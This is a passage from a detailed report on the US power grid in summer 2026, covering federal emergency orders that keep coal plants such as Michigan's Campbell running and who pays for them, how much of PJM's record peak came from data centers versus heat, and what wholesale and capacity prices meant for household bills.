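The objection applies more to relying on the orders every year than to any single order. On July 2, PJM had already used its other options in the zones around Washington, and refusing the order would only have made blackouts more likely. But an order lasts for days, while a new transmission line or power plant takes years to build. If PJM keeps needing this permission in spring, summer and autumn, data centers will in effect have a less reliable grid connection than other customers, with no contract stating how often they may have to switch or what they will receive for it.

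## Power plants kept open by federal order, and who pays for them

Since May 2025, the Department of Energy has also used Section 202(c) to stop old power plants from retiring, renewing each order about every 90 days. These orders kept seven plants in six states open in the summer of 2026. The largest is the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, whose owner had reported costs of more than $300 million by late October. A federal appeals court set aside the first Campbell order in September, but the department issued a seventh in November.

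### How these orders differ from the heat orders

| | Heat orders | Orders that block a retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | A grid operator or utility | Usually the department |
| Stated reason | A shortage expected within days | A shortage expected over months or years |
| Length | Days, 16 at most | About 90 days, then renewed |
| Main effect | Plants may exceed permit limits, or data centers may have to use their own generators | The owner has to keep the plant ready to run |

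The Department of Energy lists 14 orders issued from May to September 2026 to block plant retirements, two for each plant. It issued 12 short-term orders in the same months.

The order for Wagner Unit 4, the unit near Baltimore that had nearly used up its running hours in May, falls in between. The department extended it through November 17, making it as long as the orders that block retirements, but PJM had requested it to deal with a specific transmission limit.

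### The Campbell plant in Michigan

Campbell's three coal units, near Lake Michigan, started up in 1962, 1967 and 1980. Consumers Energy, a utility with about 1.9 million electric customers, owns nearly all of the plant. The department gives the plant's capacity as 1,420 MW.

Consumers Energy's *Cost Recovery Filing Pursuant to Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the planned closure. In December 2021, the company told MISO that it would take all three units out of service on June 1, 2025. MISO approved the plan in March 2022, and Michigan's utility regulators approved the closure that June as part of a settlement. Consumers also bought a 1,200 MW gas plant. The company expected the closure to save customers $600 million by 2040, according to States Newsroom's *Nessel vows another challenge as DOE issues 6th order* (2026).

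On May 23, 2025, eight days before the planned closing date, Wright declared an emergency in MISO's northern and central regions and ordered the plant to stay available. Six more orders followed:

| Campbell order | In force |
|---|---|
| First | May 23 to August 20, 2025 |
| Second | August 21 to November 18, 2025 |
| Third | November 19, 2025, to February 16, 2026 |
| Fourth | February 17 to May 18, 2026 |
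| Fifth | May 19 to August 16, 2026 |
| Sixth | August 17 to November 14, 2026 |
| Seventh | November 15, 2026, to February 12, 2027 |

The department often describes the closure as 15 years early, which fits only the newest unit. Consumers assumes in its filing that this unit would last until 2040 and the two older units until 2031.

During the first order, Campbell's units ran around the clock except during outages, because Consumers offered them to MISO as plants that had to run regardless of the market price. They ran less in 2026. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39*, the sixth Campbell order, Wright cites output of 1,431,336 megawatt-hours from January through May, an average of 395 MW, or 28 percent of the plant's capacity.

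There is less evidence about the summer's heat waves. The department said in August that Campbell had operated regularly at times of high demand, the American Public Power Association reported. But the August order gives no output figures after May and does not mention July 15, when MISO reached EEA 2. Campbell probably ran in early July, when MISO's coal plants together reached their highest output of the year so far. At full power on July 15, it would have supplied about 1.2 percent of MISO's peak load, or as much as a twelfth of the power MISO imported that evening.

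The reported cost of keeping the Michigan coal plant running, which appears to be net of what the plant earned by selling power, has grown steadily. It was $80 million through September 30, 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Cost to keep Michigan coal power plant running under Trump administration orders* (2025), and $180 million through March 31, 2026, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Midwestern families on the hook for $180 million*. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) puts it above $248 million in June 2026. The latest figure, more than $300 million, comes from Martucci's *CMS Energy CEO predicts data center ‘progress’ after midterms* (October 28, 2026).

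### Eddystone and the other plants

Eddystone Units 3 and 4, near Philadelphia, can burn oil or gas. Marcellus Drilling News' *DOE Orders Philly Gas-Fired Power Plants to Stay Online 3rd Time* lists each at 380 MW. The Department of Energy has repeatedly ordered PJM and the owner, Constellation Energy, to keep them available. The third order began in November 2025, and the sixth ran through November 20, 2026. At full output, the two units would supply about a fifth of the reserve PJM holds against sudden failures.

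The other five plants under order in the summer of 2026 all burn coal:

| Plant | State | Units | September 2026 order runs through |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.M. Schahfer | Indiana | 17 and 18 | December 18 |
| F.B. Culley | Indiana | 2 | December 18 |
| Craig | Colorado | 1 | December 25 |
| Centralia | Washington | 2 | December 11 |
| Stanton | Florida | 1 | November 30 |

According to POWER's log of the orders, the two Schahfer units have a combined capacity of about 847 MW, and the Culley unit has a capacity of about 103 MW. Craig Unit 1 has a capacity of about 446 MW.

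The department may have a better argument for keeping Craig open than for keeping Campbell open. Craig is in SPP's small western area, where the loss of a 250 MW coal plant reportedly contributed to the July 20 emergency. But two of Craig's owners, Tri-State and Platte River (2026), oppose the order and asked a federal appeals court in April to set it aside.

### How the cost reaches customers

The owner adds up what the plant cost during an order, then subtracts what it earned by selling power. FERC has to approve the remainder before MISO can bill it to utilities, which pass it on to their customers.

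Consumers filed its costs for the first Campbell order on January 23, 2026. They cover May 23 to August 20, 2025:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Fuel | 55.253 |
| Operation and maintenance | 11.490 |
| Depreciation | 31.467 |
| Return on investment | 20.670 |
| Property taxes, insurance and fees | 0.559 |
| Legal and other costs | 0.214 |
| **Total costs** | **119.653** |
| Market revenue | −77.672 |
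| **Left for customers to pay** | **41.981** |

Depreciation is the share of the plant's past construction cost that Consumers assigns to the period. The return pays lenders and shareholders for the money still invested in the plant. Together they total $52.1 million, more than the amount left for customers to pay. Without them, Campbell would have earned about $10.2 million more than it spent.

Michigan customers were already paying for the investment under the 2022 settlement and would have kept paying after the plant closed. Consumers has promised to refund them anything it also recovers through MISO. For the first 90 days, then, the order mostly shifted old costs from Michigan to other states. It did not shift all of those costs, because state regulators had approved cutting the return on shareholders' money from 9.9 to 9.0 percent once the plant closed, and Consumers used the higher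 rate in its filing.

Depreciation and return may also account for most of the later total. At the first order's rate, they would have reached about $287 million by the end of September 2026, close to the more than $300 million Consumers had reported by October. If Consumers calculated both totals the same way, Campbell has roughly covered its running costs, and opponents' cost figures are a poor measure of what closing the plant would have saved.

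FERC decided how to divide the bill before it considered the amount. In its *Order on Complaint* (2025), issued on August 15, FERC accepted Consumers' plan to charge utilities across MISO's northern and central regions in proportion to their load. Utility Dive reported that FERC rejected calls to charge only Michigan or to include MISO's southern region. FERC reasoned that the bill should cover the same area as the emergency Wright had declared, which includes customers in 11 states, from Montana to Kentucky.

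Consumers Energy's customers would have paid an average of about $22 each if they had to cover the whole $41.981 million. The cost per customer is much lower when it is spread across the region. The table shows the average for three assumed numbers of customer accounts.

| Accounts in the region (assumed) | Average cost for the first 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10 million | $4.20 |
| 15 million | $2.80 |
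| 20 million | $2.10 |

Divided among 15 million accounts, $300 million would come to $20 per account since May 2025, or a little over $1 a month. A typical household would pay less than that because factories and other large users account for more of the load.

Orders issued since August 2025 bar Campbell from counting as a capacity resource, so it cannot earn the payments other plants receive for promising to be available. This is another reason customers have to make up a shortfall.

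PJM had no ready method for paying Eddystone's owner. Its board started a fast-track process to create one, according to RTO Insider's *EL25-90*. FERC approved a way to recover Eddystone's costs at the same time as it approved one for Campbell.

### The dispute over whether there is an emergency

The department argues that demand is growing faster than new power plants can replace old ones. In the August order, Wright cites a 2026 survey by MISO and its states that projects load growth of 3.1 to 5.1 percent a year over five years. Consumers Energy alone has possible data center projects totaling 9 GW. NERC rated MISO at high risk of energy shortfalls over the next five years, and MISO reached EEA 2 during the January 2026 winter storm. Plants in MISO's new fast-track program will not start running for at least three years.

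Wright also argues that a closed coal plant is hard to bring back, because its workers leave, its permits and contracts lapse, and its owner may start taking it apart. This is the department's best practical argument. If Campbell had closed in 2025 and MISO ran short of power in 2028, nobody could restart the plant in time. Keeping it open for another year preserves the option of running it later.

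Opponents reply that states and MISO had already dealt with this risk. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel to Challenge New DOE Order* (2026) argues that utilities had more than replaced Campbell's output before it was due to close. Wisconsin Governor Evers (2026) told Wright in April that the Midwestern orders misused his emergency power. Daly (2026) reports in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* that environmental groups say there is no evidence Campbell ever prevented an outage. He cites a Sierra Club estimate from November 2026 that orders covering plants in six states had cost customers more than $600 million, over half of it for Campbell.

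NERC's preseason forecast for 2026 supports the opponents, because it showed that MISO would have enough capacity in extreme conditions even without the plants under federal orders. The July 15 emergency shows that such forecasts can be too optimistic, but MISO got through that day with record imports and without cutting off customers. Campbell may have helped, but it was not essential. It is also hard to call a shortage sudden when it had not occurred 14 months after the first order.

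The department's motives are also in dispute, because the administration openly wants to support coal. In the August order, Wright cites a presidential finding that coal supply is essential to national defense. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) states that the seventh Campbell order reduces energy costs. Extra supply can lower wholesale prices, but customers also have to cover the plant's shortfall, so the claim is true only if the savings exceed that shortfall.

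### The September ruling

Anyone who wants to challenge an order in court must first ask the Department of Energy to reconsider. If the department does not act within 30 days, the request counts as denied. The department issued the fifth Campbell order on May 18, and its *Notice of Denial of Rehearing by Operation of Law* (2026) confirmed such a denial on July 20, less than four weeks before the order ended. A court can therefore rarely rule before an order expires, and opponents have to challenge each renewal separately.

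Michigan and environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. At a hearing in May 2026, government lawyers argued that only the administration could decide whether an energy emergency existed, according to Canary Media. E&E News' *Judges question coal plant emergency orders* reported that the judges appeared skeptical.

On September 11, the court ruled 3–0 against the department, its first defeat over these orders (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges held that the department had not shown an emergency that called for an immediate federal response. They warned that its reading invited "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement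 as overstep*).

The ruling did not close the plant. Greene (2026) explains in *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power* that the ruling set aside only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier. The department renewed its Centralia order on the day of the ruling, its Schahfer, Culley and Craig orders later that month, and its Campbell order on November 13. It has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

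The Associated Press described the November renewal as defying the court, which is legally an overstatement because the judges had not ruled on the later orders. But the department still relies on long-term shortages, the reasoning the panel rejected, so the later orders are unlikely to survive if the ruling stands. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order* (Walton, 2026) reports that environmental groups said they were "evaluating all legal options".

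The ruling also complicates the bill for the first 90 days, because Consumers based its claim on the order that the court set aside. But Consumers also argues that the Constitution entitles it to payment because the government forced it to keep running the plant.

Opponents of the other orders have also gone to court. Bloomberg Law's *Green Groups, States Challenge DOE Power Plant Retirement Delay* (2025) reported two challenges to an Eddystone order in September 2025. In May 2026, consumer and environmental advocates told the court that the department had used its emergency power to take over long-term planning that belongs to the states (Briseño, *DOE Accused Of Stretching Emergency Power For Pa. Plant*, 2026). Other petitions challenge the second Campbell order and the first order for Stanton in Florida.

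## How much of the demand came from data centers and how much from heat

Data centers drew an estimated 6 to 7 percent of PJM's load at its July 2 peak, and about a quarter of the load in the Dominion zone. Most of the jump to PJM's record that day came from heat. But PJM expects data centers to account for nearly all of its demand growth through 2030. Customers with a small share of the load can account for most of its growth if everyone else's use stays roughly flat.

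### What data centers were drawing at the peak

The best measurements of data center demand in PJM date from the summer of 2025. In a May report on the accuracy of its forecasts, PJM (2026) lists July 2025 data center peaks of 5,563 MW in the Dominion zone, 1,726 MW in American Electric Power's zone, which includes central Ohio, 623 MW around Chicago and 255 MW in New Jersey. They add up to 8,167 MW, about 5 percent of PJM's highest load that year. The true total was probably a little higher, because the report has no measurements for most other zones. According to *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026), utilities supply the measurements and PJM will publish them every May, so figures for summer 2026 are not yet available.

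Utility Dive reports that Dominion's data center demand has grown by 20 percent a year for ten years. If all of PJM's data centers grew at that rate, they were drawing roughly 9.8 GW by July 2026. SynMax, a company that sells energy data, forecast in its *PJM 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* (2026) a net 3.1 GW of new data center load by August, which would bring the total to about 11.3 GW.

The same 20 percent growth puts data center demand in the Dominion zone at about 6.7 GW, close to the 6.4 GW that Dominion gives as the combined maximum of its two largest clusters. Dominion's all-time peak was 24,678 MW, on a cold day in January 2025 (JoJack, 2026). Data centers would make up 26 or 27 percent of a load that high. Their share is larger when other customers use less, and it was probably over a third on the morning of July 22, when load in the zone was 17.4 GW.

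ERCOT counts large loads of all kinds, including cryptocurrency miners. It has approved 9,456 MW of them to start drawing power and observed 4,370 MW of use in July. The 4,370 MW figure is the sum of each site's highest use that month, so the sites' combined use at any one moment was lower, especially on July 22 if many switched off to reduce their transmission charges. But the figure leaves out data centers without this approval.

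| | Estimated load | Share of peak load |
|---|---|---|
| PJM data centers, July 2025 | 8.2 GW | 5 percent |
| PJM data centers, July 2026 | 10 to 11 GW | 6 to 7 percent |
| Dominion zone data centers, July 2026 | 6.4 to 6.7 GW | About a quarter |
| ERCOT approved large loads, July 2026 | Up to 4.4 GW | Under 5 percent |

Headlines such as Wittenberg and Storrow's *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (2026) suggest that data center load was at a record too. It almost certainly was, since it has grown every year, but no published measurement for PJM confirms it yet. Much larger numbers in news coverage often refer to requests and contracts. Dominion's figures show how far these are from actual use:

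| Dominion's data center business | GW |
|---|---|
| Connection requests, February 2026 | 70 |
| Contracts at all stages, July 2025 | 47 |
| Contracts for electric service, July 2025 | 9.8 |
| Use at the 2025 peak | 4 |

The last three figures come from a letter to PJM by Blackwell (2026), who runs Dominion's data center practice. They cover only the company's own customers, while the zone also includes data centers that cooperatives supply. Blackwell expects the company's data centers to reach 16.6 GW of demand by 2046, about a third of the contracted 47 GW. One reason for the gap is that sites fill up slowly. *Data Center Forecasting*, a set of utility slides, gives a fill-up time of three to five years for cloud companies and five to seven for companies that rent space to others.

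### How a constant load helps set a record

Because data centers draw nearly constant power, they raise the peak on every day, and on the hottest day that can make the difference between a high load and a record. Take an invented grid with a record of 165 GW:

| | Mild day | Hot day | Extreme day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 10 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| All other load | 110 GW | 151 GW | 158 GW |
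| Total | 120 GW | 161 GW | 168 GW |

Only the extreme day breaks the record. Its load would be 158 GW without the data centers and 161 GW without the extreme heat, both below the record, so it makes little sense to attribute the record to heat or data centers alone.

PJM's load on July 2 probably beat its 2006 record by 2.6 GW. Without about 10 GW of data center demand, it would have been some 7 GW below that record. Even two years of data center growth, about 3 GW at Dominion's rate, is slightly more than the 2.6 GW margin.

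SPP's eastern area broke its demand record on July 27, although data centers are only a small part of its load.

Data centers probably contributed more to PJM's emergencies than their 6 to 7 percent share suggests, because more than half of their load is in the Dominion zone, behind the transmission limit that caused PJM's most serious problems.

### Comparing days with the same weather

One way to separate heat from growth is to compare days with similar weather in different years. Dajewski lists the average high across PJM, weighted by electricity use, and an index that combines temperature and humidity:

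| Date | Average high | Index | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2013 | 93°F | 83 | 157.5 GW |
| July 25, 2016 | 93°F | 83 | 150.2 GW |
| July 16, 2024 | 93°F | 83 | 152.6 GW |
| June 23, 2025 | 95°F | 84 | 160.2 GW |
| July 1, 2026 | 95°F | 84 | 161.6 GW |
| July 2, 2026 | 97°F | 85 | 168.3 GW |
| July 3, 2026 | 95°F | 84 | 159.4 GW |

Load on July 1, 2026, was 1.4 GW, or 0.9 percent, higher than on June 23, 2025, in the same weather. That is close to the 1.6 GW that data centers would have added at Dominion's growth rate. July 2 was 2 degrees hotter than July 1, and load was 6.7 GW higher. Just over 80 percent of the 8.1 GW increase from the June 2025 peak to the July 2 record therefore came with the hotter weather.

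Comparing the July 2 peak with PJM's preseason forecast gives a similar result. PJM expected a peak of 156.4 GW in a typical summer, which already included the data centers it thought would be running, but the July 2 peak was about 12 GW higher. The average high was 93 degrees on four of the six peak days that Dajewski lists from 2012 to 2024, so July 2 was about 4 degrees hotter than a typical peak day. From June 30 to July 1, load rose by about 2.4 GW for each degree. At that rate, 4 degrees would add 9.5 GW, or about 80 percent of the gap. PJM spokesperson Daniel Lockwood also attributed the high demand forecast for July 2 to hot weather, Wittenberg and Storrow report.

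The 1.4 GW estimate of underlying growth is much less certain. PJM rounds temperatures to whole degrees, so two days recorded at 95 degrees can differ by almost a full degree. That difference alone could change load by more than 2 GW.

Demand response also makes these figures harder to compare. The 160.2 GW for June 2025 appears to be measured load, because Energy GPS lists the same number as metered. PJM has also published 161.3 GW for that month's peak. If the higher figure adds back the load customers cut, growth shrinks to 0.3 GW. The July 2 figure adds back all the cuts PJM expected. If customers made only 67 percent of those cuts, as in summer 2025, load rose by 4.7 GW from July 1 to July 2 instead of 6.7 GW. That would be about 2.3 GW per degree, close to the rate of the day before.

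The holiday probably reduced load as well. July 3 had the same average weather as July 1, but its load was 2.2 GW lower, partly because businesses had closed and customers were cutting their use. Some people may already have been away on July 1, which would hide part of the year's growth. New rooftop solar panels hide more of that growth by reducing what homes draw from the grid. Heat also builds up in walls and roofs over several days, so air conditioners work harder later in a heat wave, even at the same outdoor temperature.

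Energy GPS plots PJM's evening load against the temperature in Philadelphia and finds that load at a given temperature has risen from year to year, which it attributes "in no small part" to data centers. One city's temperature is a crude measure of weather across a grid that reaches Chicago, but the pattern makes it more likely that weather alone doesn't explain the growth in load.

### Why data centers dominate the forecast

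In similar weather, PJM's load was almost 5 GW lower in 2024 than in 2013, even though data center load rose sharply over roughly the same period. If Dominion's data center load grew 20 percent a year, it would have risen from about 0.6 GW in 2015 to 4 GW in 2025. Other demand must therefore have fallen, probably because of more efficient lights and appliances, rooftop solar and changes in industry. At first, new data centers only made up for this decline.

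PJM expects data centers to add much more to demand by 2030. FactSet (2026) cites PJM's forecast that peak load will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers adding about 30 GW, or 94 percent of the growth. PJM has described 30 GW as the upper end of data center growth between 2025 and 2030.

The 94 percent depends heavily on how much demand utilities expect from their customers. Slides by PJM (2026) show that PJM removes existing data centers from its load history, forecasts the remaining load and then adds data centers back. Utilities submit the expected data center load, and PJM decides how much of it to accept.

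A shortage of power plants may also limit this growth. *LAS Meeting* (Stover and Patria, 2026), a presentation by PJM's outside consultants at Charles River Associates, found too little supply for the data centers in PJM's 2026 forecast. The consultants expect a shortfall to begin in 2027–28 and deepen to about 30 GW below the reserve requirement in the early 2030s. Some data centers might then open later, move to another region or generate their own power. The consultants were still revising their forecast in August.

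Data centers, including ones not yet built, accounted for 9 percent of PJM's wholesale power price through July, according to Utility Dive.

### The forecasts that fell before the summer

In May, Bloomberg reported that several grids had lowered their summer forecasts because data centers and other large users were connecting more slowly than expected. In its January forecast, PJM (2026) cut the expected 2026 peak by 2,564 MW, or 1.6 percent. The American Public Power Association attributes less than half of that cut, 0.7 percentage points, to large loads. It attributes 0.5 points to the economy and 0.1 to electric vehicles.

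Stricter rules explain part of the reduction for large loads. PJM now counts projects due in the next few years only if the customer has made a firm commitment, so some of the data centers it removed may have been unlikely to open in 2026 anyway. But some data centers were also delayed. SynMax estimated that about 2.2 GW of the 5.6 GW of data center load due by August would probably be late, mostly at the sites of the largest technology companies.

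The delays strengthen the case that heat caused most of the overshoot on July 2. PJM had lowered its forecast, yet demand peaked 12 GW above it. Data centers could have drawn more than PJM expected, but an error the size of the one in July 2025 would explain only a small part of the 12 GW. That month, data centers in the four measured zones alone used 8.2 GW, against a forecast of 7.7 GW for all of PJM.

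### Texas broke its record in milder heat

In Texas, underlying growth played a larger part. According to S&P Global, the average temperature on July 21 was 89.9 degrees, almost 4 degrees below the record set in July 2022, but load still passed the 2023 peak by about 1.9 GW. The next day was 1.6 degrees hotter, and load rose by another 3.9 GW. Texas therefore broke its demand record without exceptional heat, although the extra heat on July 22 tripled the margin.

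Data centers account for only part of the growth. Grid Status compared load and temperature by region and found that load in the South Central region was several thousand megawatts higher than before at the same temperature. Load also jumped in the small West region, where OpenAI's Stargate data center campus in Abilene has partly opened. FactSet's *ERCOT Prices Remain Steady Despite Record Load* (2026) puts the increase near the campus at about 400 MW since 2025. That was the largest new load in Texas so far in 2026, but equals about 7 percent of the increase in peak load since 2023.

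FactSet also lists a liquefied natural gas plant at Corpus Christi and a steel mill at Sinton among the new loads. S&P Global's analysts add oil and gas production and population growth. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, told senators that Texas was growing "beyond data centers significantly", Cobler reports.

Cryptocurrency mining has also grown by 466 MW since September 2025, according to Electrical Contractor's *Electricity Demand Could Break Records This Summer in Texas* (2026). Miners often switch off when they expect a monthly peak, so they add more to total electricity use than to record peak demand. The magazine also cites ERCOT's forecast that large loads of all kinds would grow by about 1,725 MW from May to September.

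ERCOT's monthly totals give a rough upper limit on how much demand round-the-clock users added over the past year. The peak was 9.4 GW higher in July 2026 than in July 2025, while generation over the month rose by 3,704 gigawatt-hours, an average of 5.0 GW. A data center that draws the same power all month raises the average and the peak equally, so unless other use fell, new constant loads can explain at most 5.0 GW of the increase in the peak. The actual amount was probably much smaller, because hot nights and more residents also raised the average. The rest of the increase must have come from users who need more power on hot afternoons, or from large users who cut back less than in 2025.

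Growth in cooler months is better evidence of a lasting change in demand than growth in summer. Hitachi Energy, which makes grid equipment, found that demand in Texas grew 9 percent from October 2025 to March 2026, compared with 2 percent in the rest of the country. According to Electrical Contractor, the company attributed much of this growth to data centers. Summer heat cannot explain the increase, though winter weather may have contributed.

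### Climate change's part in the heat

Two groups of scientists studied the early July heat wave, and both concluded that climate change had made it worse. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil Fuels Are Heating America's 250th Birthday* (2026) estimates heat stress from temperature and humidity across a large area of the eastern United States and Canada. Five days of such humid heat would have been "virtually impossible" before the planet warmed by 1.4°C, and even today they have less than a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in any year.

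The temperatures were much less unusual than the humidity. In today's climate, the scientists expect five days with daytime temperatures this high about once every six years, and nights this warm about once every three. Their main data set suggests that warming raised the daytime highs by about 0.9°C (1.7°F), but the uncertainty range runs from slightly below zero to 1.8°C. A second data set, which ends in 2025, shows a slight decline in extreme daytime highs. The group also published its analysis during the heat wave and relied partly on forecasts.

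ClimaMeter (2026) found that weather patterns like the heat dome, the stalled area of high pressure behind the heat wave, now bring temperatures up to about 2.5°C (4.5°F) higher than similar patterns did in earlier decades. Natural variability probably played a smaller part.

Heat spread across the Midwest and South later in July. Climate Central's *Climate change is intensifying an extreme and widespread U.S. heat wave* (2026) estimated from forecasts that climate change had made the heat at least five times more likely in large areas of the country. July 2026 was the hottest month on record in the United States, according to eNCA's *US had hottest month on record in July* (2026).

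At 2.4 GW per degree, the 1.7°F of warming that World Weather Attribution estimated would have added roughly 4 GW to PJM's load on July 2, more than the margin by which PJM probably broke its record. The effect could also have been close to zero, given the uncertainty about daytime highs. The most warming ClimaMeter found anywhere in the region, 4.5°F, would imply about 11 GW, roughly as much as the load of all PJM's data centers, but the average effect across PJM was probably smaller.

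## What the summer cost electricity customers

Wholesale electricity in PJM cost $124.30 per megawatt-hour in July 2026, 30 percent more than in July 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Few households pay wholesale prices directly, so the heat raised most July bills mainly because people used more air conditioning. Heatmap's *Electricity Bills Were Higher Than Ever in July* (2026) puts the average US household's bill that month at a record $217.

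### Which parts of a bill a heat wave moves

A household's rate covers the wholesale cost of its power, the local lines that deliver it, the utility's other expenses, and taxes. Most of the wholesale cost is for the electricity itself, which PJM prices hour by hour. The rest includes capacity payments, which go to power plants and demand response customers for promising to be available, and transmission charges, which pay for the high-voltage lines.

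A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month uses one megawatt-hour. The market monitor's figures per megawatt-hour therefore show what it cost to supply such a household in July, before the local lines and taxes:

| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $62.41 | $86.90 |
| Capacity | $16.30 | $18.09 |
| Transmission | $15.48 | $16.88 |
| Reserves and other grid services | $1.01 | $1.80 |
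| Administration | $0.58 | $0.63 |
| **Total** | **$95.79** | **$124.30** |

Energy accounted for 86 percent of the increase. PJM's total cost rose from $7.95 billion to $10.19 billion, although customers used about 1 percent less electricity than in July 2025. The record peak came from a few extreme days in a month when demand was otherwise no higher than the year before.

PJM sets the capacity price in an auction long before the summer, so a heat wave cannot change it. Hot weather lowers the capacity cost per megawatt-hour, because PJM collects about the same amount every day and spreads it over more megawatt-hours. That cost fell from $22.13 in May to $18.09 in July, even though a higher capacity price took effect on June 1.

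Most households pay a rate that stays the same for months at a time. Their utility owns power plants or buys much of its power in advance. If its costs are higher than expected, it usually needs regulators' permission to recover them later.

### The price spikes of early July

On July 2, day-ahead prices rose above $2,000 per megawatt-hour in parts of PJM. Torres (2026), in *Queue the Fireworks*, written that day for the market data company Yes Energy, also reports four-digit prices in New York and MISO. In New York City the price exceeded $1,100. The main PJM prices, from Torres, Micek and FactSet, were as follows:

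| PJM price | Per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Western hub, day-ahead, average over July 2 peak hours | $479.27 |
| Western hub, day-ahead, highest hour of July 2 | $1,222.75 |
| All of PJM, real-time, average for July 1–3 | $348 |
| All of PJM, real-time, highest hour of July 1–3 | $1,870 |
| Dominion zone, real-time, average for July 1–3 | $467 |
| Dominion zone, real-time, highest hour of July 1–3 | Above $2,120 |

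The western hub is a set of locations whose average price traders use as a benchmark. The $479.27 price was a record for a summer day, but it had reached $890.01 during a winter storm in January.

Torres called the July 2 price spike "a pure demand story" in which nothing had broken. That description fits the day-ahead price, which traders had settled before the generators failed at around 5 p.m. Congestion also contributed to the spike. Torres notes that new bottlenecks in the Dominion zone, including a 500-kilovolt line from Morrisville to Spotsylvania, had been raising prices at the western hub since June.

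Texas avoided such prices. When load there set its record three weeks later, real-time power cost less than $30.

### Why a few expensive hours add little to a yearly bill

A household that drew an average of 2 kilowatts through the 16 peak hours of July 2 would have used 32 kilowatt-hours. That electricity would cost $15.34 at $479.27 per megawatt-hour, compared with $1.92 at a more ordinary $60. The difference is about $13, or a little over $1 a month if the utility spreads it over a year. Even at $2,000 per megawatt-hour, running an air conditioner, oven and dryer that together draw 3 kilowatts would cost $6 an hour.

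The real effect is usually smaller because the utility bought part of its power in advance at a fixed price. Customers also get some of the congestion cost back. When transmission lines into a zone are full, buyers there pay more than distant power plants receive, and PJM returns much of the surplus to utilities and suppliers that hold rights to it. In July these credits came to about $9 per megawatt-hour.

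PJM reports an average real-time price of $102 for July, compared with $59 in July 2025 and $47 in July 2024. Without July 1 to 3, the 2026 average would have been between $70 and $75, so those three days account for about two-thirds of the increase from 2025.

Over a full year, the effect is again small. The monitor's monthly figures add up to about $85 billion for the 12 months through July 2026, and the whole July increase of $2.2 billion is less than 3 percent of that. January cost $15.2 billion, about 50 percent more than July.

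Some businesses and a few households have rates that follow the hourly price, so they paid for the spikes immediately. Everyone else may pay a little more later, because suppliers that expect more days like July 2 will charge higher fixed rates.

### How PJM buys capacity

For each delivery year, which runs from June through May, PJM forecasts the peak load and adds a reserve margin, 20 percent in the latest auction. Power plant owners and demand response providers then offer capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and every accepted seller receives the same price, which depends on the most expensive capacity PJM needs. A plant can sell only the output PJM expects from it when the grid is at greatest risk, rather than its full capacity.

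PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists the results. Prices are in dollars per megawatt per day, usually written as MW-day.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | $3.9 billion |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| **2026/27** | **$329.17** | **$16.1 billion** |
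| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

Since June 1, 2026, the price has been $329.17, 22 percent more than the year before. The total cost rose only about 10 percent, because some zones had paid far more than the general price in 2025/26. When it announced the result, PJM (2025) expected modest cost increases in most areas and decreases in some.

The $16.4 billion auction reported in mid-July 2026 was for 2028/29, so customers will not start paying for it until June 2028. PJM based the auction on its January load forecast, so the July heat did not increase the amount it sought to buy. PJM (2026) also warns that $16.4 billion is not the total customers will pay, because many utilities own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

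The last three auctions all ended at a price cap, which Utility Dive attributes to an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM estimates that without the cap, the 2028/29 price would have been $554.72, or $776.69 around Chicago, and the total would have been $13.3 billion higher. The market monitor had estimated that the cap saved $13.1 billion in the previous two auctions.

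PJM bought 6.8 GW less capacity for 2028/29 than its reliability standard requires. Its simulation suggests that it would have bought only 77 MW more without the price cap, because owners had little else to offer. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 MW of the capacity sold. PJM points out that a cap can also discourage investment in new plants, and higher prices might bring in more capacity over several years. In this auction, however, higher prices would mostly have raised payments to existing plants.

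### What the price means for one household

Take a household that draws 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 MW, when load across PJM is at its highest. At the price now in force, its capacity costs

0.003 MW × $329.17 × 365 days = $360 a year.

PJM then multiplies the household's peak by a factor that adds the reserve margin and adjusts for how it counts power plants' capacity. The factor is 0.926 for 2027/28 and 0.940 for 2028/29. At a rounded factor of 0.93, the cost is about $335 a year, or $28 a month.

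Without the factor, capacity for the same household would have cost $32 in 2024/25 and $296 in 2025/26. Most of the increase therefore came in June 2025. The June 2026 increase added about $65 a year, or $5.40 a month. The comparison with 2024/25 is rough because PJM has since changed how it counts capacity.

Only electricity used during PJM's peak hours counts toward this charge. If the household used 1 kilowatt less during those hours, its supplier would eventually save about $110 a year. On an ordinary flat rate, the household would receive little of those savings.

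### How much of the capacity cost data centers cause

Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centers caused $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the cost of PJM's 2028/29 auction. Across the last four auctions, it puts their share at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent (July *Market Monitor Report*, Monitoring Analytics, 2026). It compares auction revenue with and without data centers in PJM's load forecast. The forecast for 2028/29 includes 21.5 GW of data center load, about 13 percent of the peak.

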